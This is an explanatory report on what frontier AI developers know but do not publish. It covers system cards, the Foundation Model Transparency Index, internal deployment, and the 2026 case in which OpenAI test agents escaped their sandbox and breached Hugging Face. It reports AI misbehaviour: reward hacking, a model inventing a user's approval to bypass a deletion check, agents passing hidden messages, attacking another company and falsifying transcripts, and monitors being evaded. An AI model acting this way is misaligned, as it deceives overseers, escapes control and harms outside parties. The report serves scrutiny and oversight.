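# What AI developers know but do not publish, and how the public comes to learn it

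## What is an internal practice, and how does knowledge of it leave a company?

An internal practice is anything an AI developer does or observes, while building, testing, using, securing or monitoring its models, that outsiders cannot see from the product. Someone using ChatGPT or Claude cannot see what data the developer trained the model on, which safety tests the model failed during development, or what work it did for the company's own engineers before anyone else could use it.

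Disclosure is the release of information about an internal practice to someone outside the company, whether a regulator, a chosen expert or everyone. Public awareness is what people with no special interest in AI have heard and understood, which researchers measure with surveys. A company can disclose a fact on its website while nearly everyone remains unaware of it.

Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (laws define them by computing power and revenue). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. A few developers are very open about their methods, but the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test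 and safeguard most advanced models, and least about the systems that companies use only internally.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

The work falls into overlapping stages. A model starts as a neural network, a very large set of numerical connections whose strengths change during training. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other content through the network, which gradually picks up their patterns. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Staff know exactly what data went in, but outsiders get only a short description. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's training data as a "proprietary mix" of material from the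 open web, public and private datasets, and examples generated by other models. The passage names the company's web crawler but none of the datasets.

Post-training comes next, and much of it is done by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a scoring procedure rewards good results and penalises bad ones. Over many rounds, the rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Scoring can go wrong in ways that only someone reading the training records will notice. While training Mythos 5.1, staff at Anthropic found that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, so that guessing common passwords was rewarded. They then audited all the tasks in which the model operates a computer, and judged that around half encouraged cheating or made it possible.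 Customers could not have worked this out from the finished product, and outsiders know it because Anthropic published it on page 102.

During training, developers also evaluate the model, testing what it can do and how it behaves. They test successive saved copies, including variants without safeguards that are never released to the public. Staff can look at every run. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside readers have only the results the company chose to publish, and can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

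A company's employees usually work with a model long before its release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as deploying AI systems within the companies that develop them. Some writers use the term only for models that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition is more useful because engineers keep using a model to build its successor after it goes on sale.

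AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how the big AI models spend months inside the company before release. Companies use the time for safety testing, but they also have a reason to keep a good research tool away from competitors. They sometimes report the results at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, credits the next version with helping the company's engineers through software migrations they could not otherwise have done. Staff can see how long a model works without a human steering it and what share of its changes a human expert reviews, but outsiders cannot. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose both, and note that there is no standard procedure for doing so. Outsiders may not even know that the model exists. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*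 reported that three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training between July and October. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that rules for frontier AI focus on systems with outside users partly because outsiders can see and examine them.

To release a model, the developer builds it into a product with an interface and usually filters. When Fable's filters block a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Users can notice blocks in their own conversations, but the developer's staff can count them across all users. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

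Monitoring means watching how a model behaves in actual use, both inside and outside the company. Anthropic runs automated checks on its internal traffic. In fewer than 0.01% of Fable 5.1's outputs, these checks found the model getting around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user granting it. Finding such cases requires access to the logs, which only the developer has.

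### System cards and safety frameworks

Most of what outsiders know about these stages comes from two kinds of document. One is the system card, which many people also call a model card. It is the report that a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recounts that researchers proposed model cards in 2018 to document a single model, and that Meta later argued for describing the whole system around the model because risk arises there too. The cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, including a five-page table of contents.

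A long model card can still have gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review that included 100 model cards, found technical categories of information in over 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. Cards can also be late or missing. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

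A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds concerns whether a model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of new chemical and biological weapons. A model's system card reports how the model measures against such thresholds. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below that one. It treated the model as past a lower threshold, which concerns serious help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons, and so applied filters and access controls. Anthropic also periodically publishes a redacted version of a risk report covering all its models. Outside opinion of safety frameworks has been mixed at best. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, told Transformer that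 most were "inadequate, barely better than nothing".

### Who can learn a fact, and by what route

Knowledge of an internal practice starts with the team that ran the test or read the log. It can then spread to the rest of the company through chat channels and launch meetings.

Some of what a company knows is left out when it writes a report. As an experiment, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal chat channels and asked it to compare them with a near-final draft of the system card's section on the newer model's behaviour. Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate and unusually candid, but noted that staff had grouped one of the reported incidents with two similar observations that the card did not individually describe. Anthropic answered that outside partners had made those observations and that it needed a third party's approval to describe them. It was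 an odd check, because Anthropic's own model was reviewing Anthropic's report, but it revealed an omission that no outside reader could have found.

Developers also share some internal knowledge with outside testers they choose. The UK AI Security Institute, the firm Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release, Help Net Security reported. Brundage and colleagues found that such testers usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer has a large say in the timing, scope and publication of their work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most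 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR did secure the right to tell readers that redactions had taken place and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

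Companies also sometimes learn about their own models from outsiders. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a model runs during a test. Anthropic had not found this in its own tests.

Regulators are another group that may hold unpublished information. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues favour this kind of split, with high-level summaries for everyone and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties over secure channels.

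The next circle is specialist readers, the researchers, reporters and bloggers who go through a system card when it appears. Within two days of Fable 5.2's release, Zvi Mowshowitz had gone through its card section by section, compared it with METR's findings and disputed the company's conclusion about the risk from automated research (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Few people could do the same. Brundage and colleagues stress that many of the relevant details take expert judgment to interpret, even when a company releases them. The general public is the outermost and by far the largest circle.

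Facts move between these circles through five main channels. In voluntary reports, the company decides what to include and when. Legal duties set a minimum, although the company may have to report only to an authority that keeps the information confidential. Employees can take a fact directly from the innermost circle to a regulator or a newspaper, usually at some risk to themselves. The experts Transformer interviewed wanted guaranteed protection for these employees, partly because a company that fears exposure has more reason to report honestly. Courts can compel a company to hand over documents it would never have published. The press uncovers facts itself and also reports published ones to people who will never read a system card. ETV Bharat, for example, reported METR's findings to general readers within a day.

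### A failed test, from the team to the public

In an invented example, a developer has a monitoring program that should raise an alarm whenever a model tries to copy files out of its sandbox. Four engineers test it on an unreleased model with 50 staged attempts and learn that it misses nine.

They post the result in an internal channel, where a couple of hundred colleagues see it. Managers delay the launch for a week while the team repairs the monitor, and in a repeat test it misses two. An outside tester sees both results under contract and writes them up, but the developer removes the numbers because they might help someone evade the monitor. The regulator gets a quarterly summary with one sentence about gaps in monitoring that have since been reduced. The system card, published on launch day, mentions on page 143 that early tests of the monitor found "some missed attempts". A blogger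 quotes this and asks how many attempts the monitor missed, and a few thousand people read the post. Newspapers that week write about the model's price and exam scores. Nobody outside the company was harmed, so there is no victim to speak up, as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, could after its systems were breached in 2026. Three months later a pollster asks a thousand adults whether they have heard of any failure in the company's safety monitoring, and almost none have.

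The developer has disclosed the failure online, but almost no members of the public know about it. The disclosure also included less than the four engineers knew, since the figure of nine in 50 stayed among people with privileged access.

Now suppose one of the engineers thinks a week's delay is too short and sends the original result to a reporter before the launch. By the next evening, millions of people may hear "nine out of 50", even though the company has still published nothing. Quite possibly, they won't hear about the repair.

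Getting a fact about an internal practice out of the company and getting it noticed afterwards are separate problems, and they can need quite different remedies. A legal duty to publish test results in full would have put the nine missed attempts into the system card, but it would not have led more people to read page 143.

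## What do AI developers know that they do not publish?

Outsiders can list the things a developer could reasonably publish and count how many it does, though they cannot list everything it has kept to itself. A group of academics, mostly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, does this for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against a list of 100 items and found that the average company disclosed about 41. It was still the newest edition on the index's website in late July 2026.

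### How the index works

The items, or indicators, are yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and the other 36 what happens once people use it. For example, a developer earns one point for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed training data.

In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to each write a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, and two smaller firms that sell mainly to businesses, AI21 Labs and Writer. Of those that declined, one said its team was too busy and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers judged six of the remaining companies too important to leave out (Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba) and compiled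 reports on them from public documents. They also had an AI agent search the same material. It found a good deal that the researchers had missed, as well as irrelevant material that they had to discard.

Two team members scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could object or add information. On average, companies changed or clarified their answers on almost 19 indicators and gained nearly ten points, so a final score partly reflects how much effort the company put into responding.

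### The scores, and what they leave out

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three editions. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Most of the best-known developers (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) scored between 26 and 46. Five of those seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reason to aim for a very good one.

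The average in 2024 was 58, and much of the fall since then comes from changes in the index. Only nine indicators carried over unchanged, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also lists four newcomers, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, which closes roughly half the gap. Companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to write a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Anthropic was one of those that stopped.

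Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

The scorers compare a company's answer with the wording of the question, but they have no access to the training records or logs that would show whether the answer is true. A developer can earn a point without giving the information by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure or that a supplier holds the figure. Every point counts the same, so a change log, which all 13 companies publish, is worth as much as the names of licensed data sources, which only IBM gives.

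IBM's 95 is therefore only partly encouraging. IBM has shown that a business can answer nearly all of these questions and survive, but its secrets are probably worth less to a rival than OpenAI's. The company put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, while leading systems cost hundreds of millions.

### What is missing

**Training data.** Companies earned only 15% of the available points for describing the size, languages and other properties of their training data, the lowest share for any major subject. Eight companies earned none. They earned 31% for describing how they acquired the data. Newspapers have reported many deals in which developers pay publishers for material, but the developers rarely confirm what they bought. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing more. Lawsuits have also revealed that developers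 used pirated books.

**Computing power and energy.** Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power, energy and water used in their final training runs. The developers whose models probably needed the most computing power were the least open about it. Outsiders therefore have to estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, used leaked data to suggest that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Even a good estimate of the final run can miss most of the cost. IBM attributed $2 million of its $10 million in costs to the final pretraining run and $4 million to processing data. Total energy use is even harder to estimate because, although some companies publish the footprint of an average prompt, most do not publish how many prompts they handle.

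**Test results.** Twelve of the 13 companies published the results of capability tests, which also help to sell the product. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch, and only three published measurements of how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated an answer from that data.

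Safety frameworks were just as uneven. Seven companies had published risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would add safeguards or hold a model back, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI had not. Without a published threshold, someone who reads a worrying test result can't know what the company had committed to do about it.

Outsiders can test a company's internal safeguards only if the company gives them access. Anthropic gave access to David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that Rein found several new vulnerabilities.

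**Changes to models in service.** This is one of the better-covered subjects, because every company keeps a public change log. But six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had published no rules for numbering new versions and retiring old ones, so a business that builds on their models may struggle to tell which version it is using. The index also has a question about quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely. This makes the model cheaper to run but can reduce its quality. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a chatbot has become less capable.

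**Usage and misuse.** No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic went further than most by publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on monitoring after release, which includes reporting misuse and security incidents.

When developers do publish usage data, it can contradict what outsiders believe. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared well-known forecasts with new figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The forecasts extrapolate from benchmarks whose tasks a computer can mark right or wrong. Real work inside the companies was messier, and the tasks that AI could reliably finish were much shorter than the forecasts implied. Naam used hardly any figures from Anthropic because it had released less detailed data.

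**Unreleased models.** OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months, according to Buck Shlegeris's post for the safety research group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Unreleased models can also distort outsiders' view of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's study of Anthropic included some unreleased models, and the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace when the newest of them were counted. Anthropic cut passages from METR's report, including the analysis of what might slow this progress down.

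### What outsiders would need to know about internal use

The index barely covers models that companies use internally. To fill that gap, Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers in four categories and consider the possible drawbacks of answering them.

The questions about capabilities cover how an internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to models doing sensitive work. The answers would help outsiders judge the pace of progress. If the internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders could also infer what safety training it has probably had. But figures on computing power expose a company's strategy, and news of a sudden shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up too. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the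 public after a short delay, with summary figures in place of raw ones. Since the tests are expensive to run, developers could report scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

Usage covers which jobs the models do and how closely people supervise them. This matters because mistakes in some jobs can spread. For instance, a faulty model that produces training data could pass its faults on to its successor. Companies may worry about showing rivals how they work, but Charnock and colleagues think general descriptions would mostly address this. Embarrassment is harder to avoid, because a company might have to admit that a model works for days with hardly any human supervision. Even if the public sees only a summary, a regulator who sees the details may not like them. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from finding such problems early. That is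 a good argument when a company would otherwise have missed the problem, but a weaker one when it already knows.

For safety mitigations, developers would describe how they monitor internal models, whether they have tried to get a model to fool its monitors, and how the model scores on tests for misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Some evidence already suggests that letting outsiders examine safeguards improves them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their filters. The testers found several ways to get past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. But a detailed public description of a safeguard could help an attacker or a misaligned model get past it.

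Governance rules set out who may use an internal model, which uses the company forbids, what the company will do if the model behaves alarmingly, and how often it reviews these rules. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure creates a record against which outsiders can check a company's later conduct. Written rules suit that purpose especially well. Disclosing them also looks less commercially risky than disclosing computing power. The proposal asks only for the approximate number and seniority of people with access to an unreleased model, not a precise list that could help a thief.

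### A record that OpenAI had kept to itself

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that fill in one of these gaps in some detail. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well the company's models have predicted unseen text after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, starting with GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT.

To measure this, researchers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, and average over all *N* tokens:

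*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(next token | the text so far)

The result, *L*, is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%, and a recent model scored about 0.76, or 47%. A model has to understand a lot about a program to predict the next piece of it even slightly better. OpenAI tested the models on its own private code, so hardly anyone outside the company could have made the measurement.

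Pachocki also said that OpenAI staff had been giving their models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began when they switched to the model at about 0.76. Solutions then appeared one after another in a Slack thread. OpenAI expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss record, which covers 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation leaves out an unreleased internal model.

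Before 2026, the loss was nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over that period, OpenAI's products improved almost entirely because of what it did after pretraining.

The curve calls for caution because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and its sample of unseen text was small. Some readers wondered whether these factors caused the bend, although Mowshowitz doubts it. The measurement also misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and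 o3.

OpenAI's post does not give the computing power used for each model, so outsiders cannot check the company's explanation for the acceleration or separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. It said automation played a smaller part, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

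Other companies soon followed. Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's test text, reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. According to IT之家, Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. A year earlier, Anthropic had scored zero on computing power in the transparency index.

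### How far ahead are the insiders?

Shlegeris, who works outside the frontier AI developers, thinks their staff are only slightly ahead of outsiders in what they know. The post estimates that a job at one of these companies is about as useful, for making AI go well, as a crystal ball that sees two and a half months into the future. Staff whom Shlegeris asked tended to give a similar figure.

One reason is that employees see only some of the secrets of one company. Competition also pushes developers to release models soon after finishing them. And models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones, which suggests that the leaders don't have many decisive tricks. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety work: how companies train a model's character, what goes wrong, and how managers react to bad news. Technical secrets have mattered least, with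 a few exceptions. For example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against the amount of training data before Google DeepMind published the rule.

OpenAI's record gives this view some support. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that public information largely explained the bend in the curve. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had then described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Some outsiders had expected a recovery even earlier. In October 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, which estimates the computing power behind models, told the publication Transformer that they expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining than GPT-4.5.

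But gw was explaining a chart that OpenAI had already published, and did not claim to be certain. Outsiders had a rough explanation without the numbers. They also waited much longer than two and a half months for the numbers, since the bend dates from February and the record came out in November. In the meantime, customers could use many of the new models and see that they were better, but they couldn't see how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

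Anthropic's case is harder to reconcile with a small gap. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration there, and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR estimated a speed-up of around two times. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying as much in public. But they had not published the evidence, so a cautious outsider had some reason to wait for it.

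Shlegeris is also unusually well placed for an outsider, constantly talking to researchers at these companies and hearing their gossip, so almost everyone else is further behind. Shlegeris expects even well-connected outsiders to fall further behind if AI begins to speed up research so much that one company pulls clearly ahead, because that company would be under less pressure to release its models. Faster progress would also mean that a delay of the same length hides more of it. Over two and a half months, OpenAI's loss fell by less than 0.005 at the pace before February 2026, but it falls by about 0.03 at the later pace, which is roughly 40% of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

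## How did the facts of the 2026 Hugging Face breach come out?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The public learned the facts gradually, over more than two months, from Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside investigators and OpenAI employees. Several of these sources published dated accounts, so outsiders can compare the day OpenAI learned a fact with the day the public did, which is rarely possible.

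### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

The models ran as agents, with each copy working through a task by itself, issuing commands and reacting to the results. OpenAI meant to keep most of these copies apart. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to training runs in May. Many agents shared a store of software packages, and one that was missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

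At about that time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In its account of May, OpenAI did not name the team or explain whom the team told. Training continued. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which the software developer Simon Willison compiled from a talk by OpenAI, the company began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. This model could read the messages that earlier models had left, and it later carried out most of the attack.

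Staff saw more signs over the next few weeks. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store out of service, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the security flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. It resumed testing on 7 July.

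OpenAI says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But its responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. Communication inside the company therefore failed before anyone had to decide what to tell the public.

### How the victim and OpenAI found each other

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company had fixed the vulnerabilities and informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. It said the model might be a jailbroken commercial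 one or an unrestricted one that anyone can download, but did not mention the possibility that the agents had escaped from a developer's own test.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that they could run on their own machines. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack, whose source was still unknown.

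OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity in its research network, and staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

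OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day. It blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, but left out that agents had broken through its restrictions in May and taken over part of the system by 5 July. It also credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team had discovered what the agents were doing on OpenAI's own network, but needed Hugging Face's help to connect that with the breach.

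### What came out after the admission

Three days after the admission, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for OpenAI to explain itself. In late July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the breach that ran to 23 pages when a reporter for Fortune (2026) printed it out. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI contributed to this document but did not publish its own full account until a month later.

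OpenAI updated its post on 28 July to say that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on a podcast that the attack had forced the company to pause model training.

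Outsiders first heard about the events of May on 5 August, when OpenAI gave a last-minute talk at the security conference Black Hat. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported the story for general readers the next day. Willison's timeline of the talk dates the first response by OpenAI's staff to 4 July. Outsiders learned only from the technical report of 26 August that people at the company had noticed something in late May and had let a test continue in June.

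The next major revelation came from OpenAI employees. On 29 September, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Their article, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, drew on messages the newspaper had seen. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. The article disclosed that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

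OpenAI had already conceded much of the employees' point. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, acknowledged that OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' written reasoning had not covered these tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to the emails, executives had heard about the weakness beforehand. Acting on the warnings might not have prevented the breach, since the monitoring available in the spring may have been worse than in August.

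The delays varied enormously:

| Made public | What became known | Channel | How long after OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | The victim's notice | OpenAI did not yet know that its models were involved |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI's blog | 1 day |
| Late July | The course of the attack inside Hugging Face | The victim's reconstruction | Unclear, as both companies were still investigating |
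| 28 July | Agents had used accounts on other services | Update to OpenAI's post | 8 days for the first account |
| 5 August | Agents had been leaving each other messages since May | Conference talk | About 10 weeks after a team first saw this |
| 5 August | Agents had taken over an internal system before the breach | Conference talk | 1 month |
| 26 August | Staff had noticed warning signs in late May and on 27 June | OpenAI's technical report | 3 months and 2 months |
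| 26 August | About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face | Independent investigation | Unclear, but OpenAI had copied the message board by 20 July |
| 29 September | Employees had warned executives about monitoring | The press | Probably 4 months or more |

OpenAI took much longer to disclose the facts that only its own staff knew than the one that another company could have revealed at any moment. The delay does not prove that OpenAI was hiding those facts, because it had an enormous volume of logs to work through, and the team in May had seen only a small part of what was going on. That explanation is weaker for the events of 27 June and 5 July, because staff had already investigated both when OpenAI published its first post.

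### What METR could see

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the record. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which presents their findings, came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

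The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and around 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had at first given them only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. To check how complete this set was, they chose 100 messages at random and looked in it for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so they believed they had a bit over 90% of the activity.

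Their report showed that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, when people had previously thought that only one or two had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 95% were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had both said in July. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers and would fail them if they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check.

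Some agents also tried to falsify the records that investigators would later rely on. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, where the agent appeared to run one command but had substituted another. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and it and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI requested. This scope excluded the events of May, the later break-in on OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include confirming it. They therefore could not establish who at OpenAI had known what, and the dates of the early warnings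 come from OpenAI alone.

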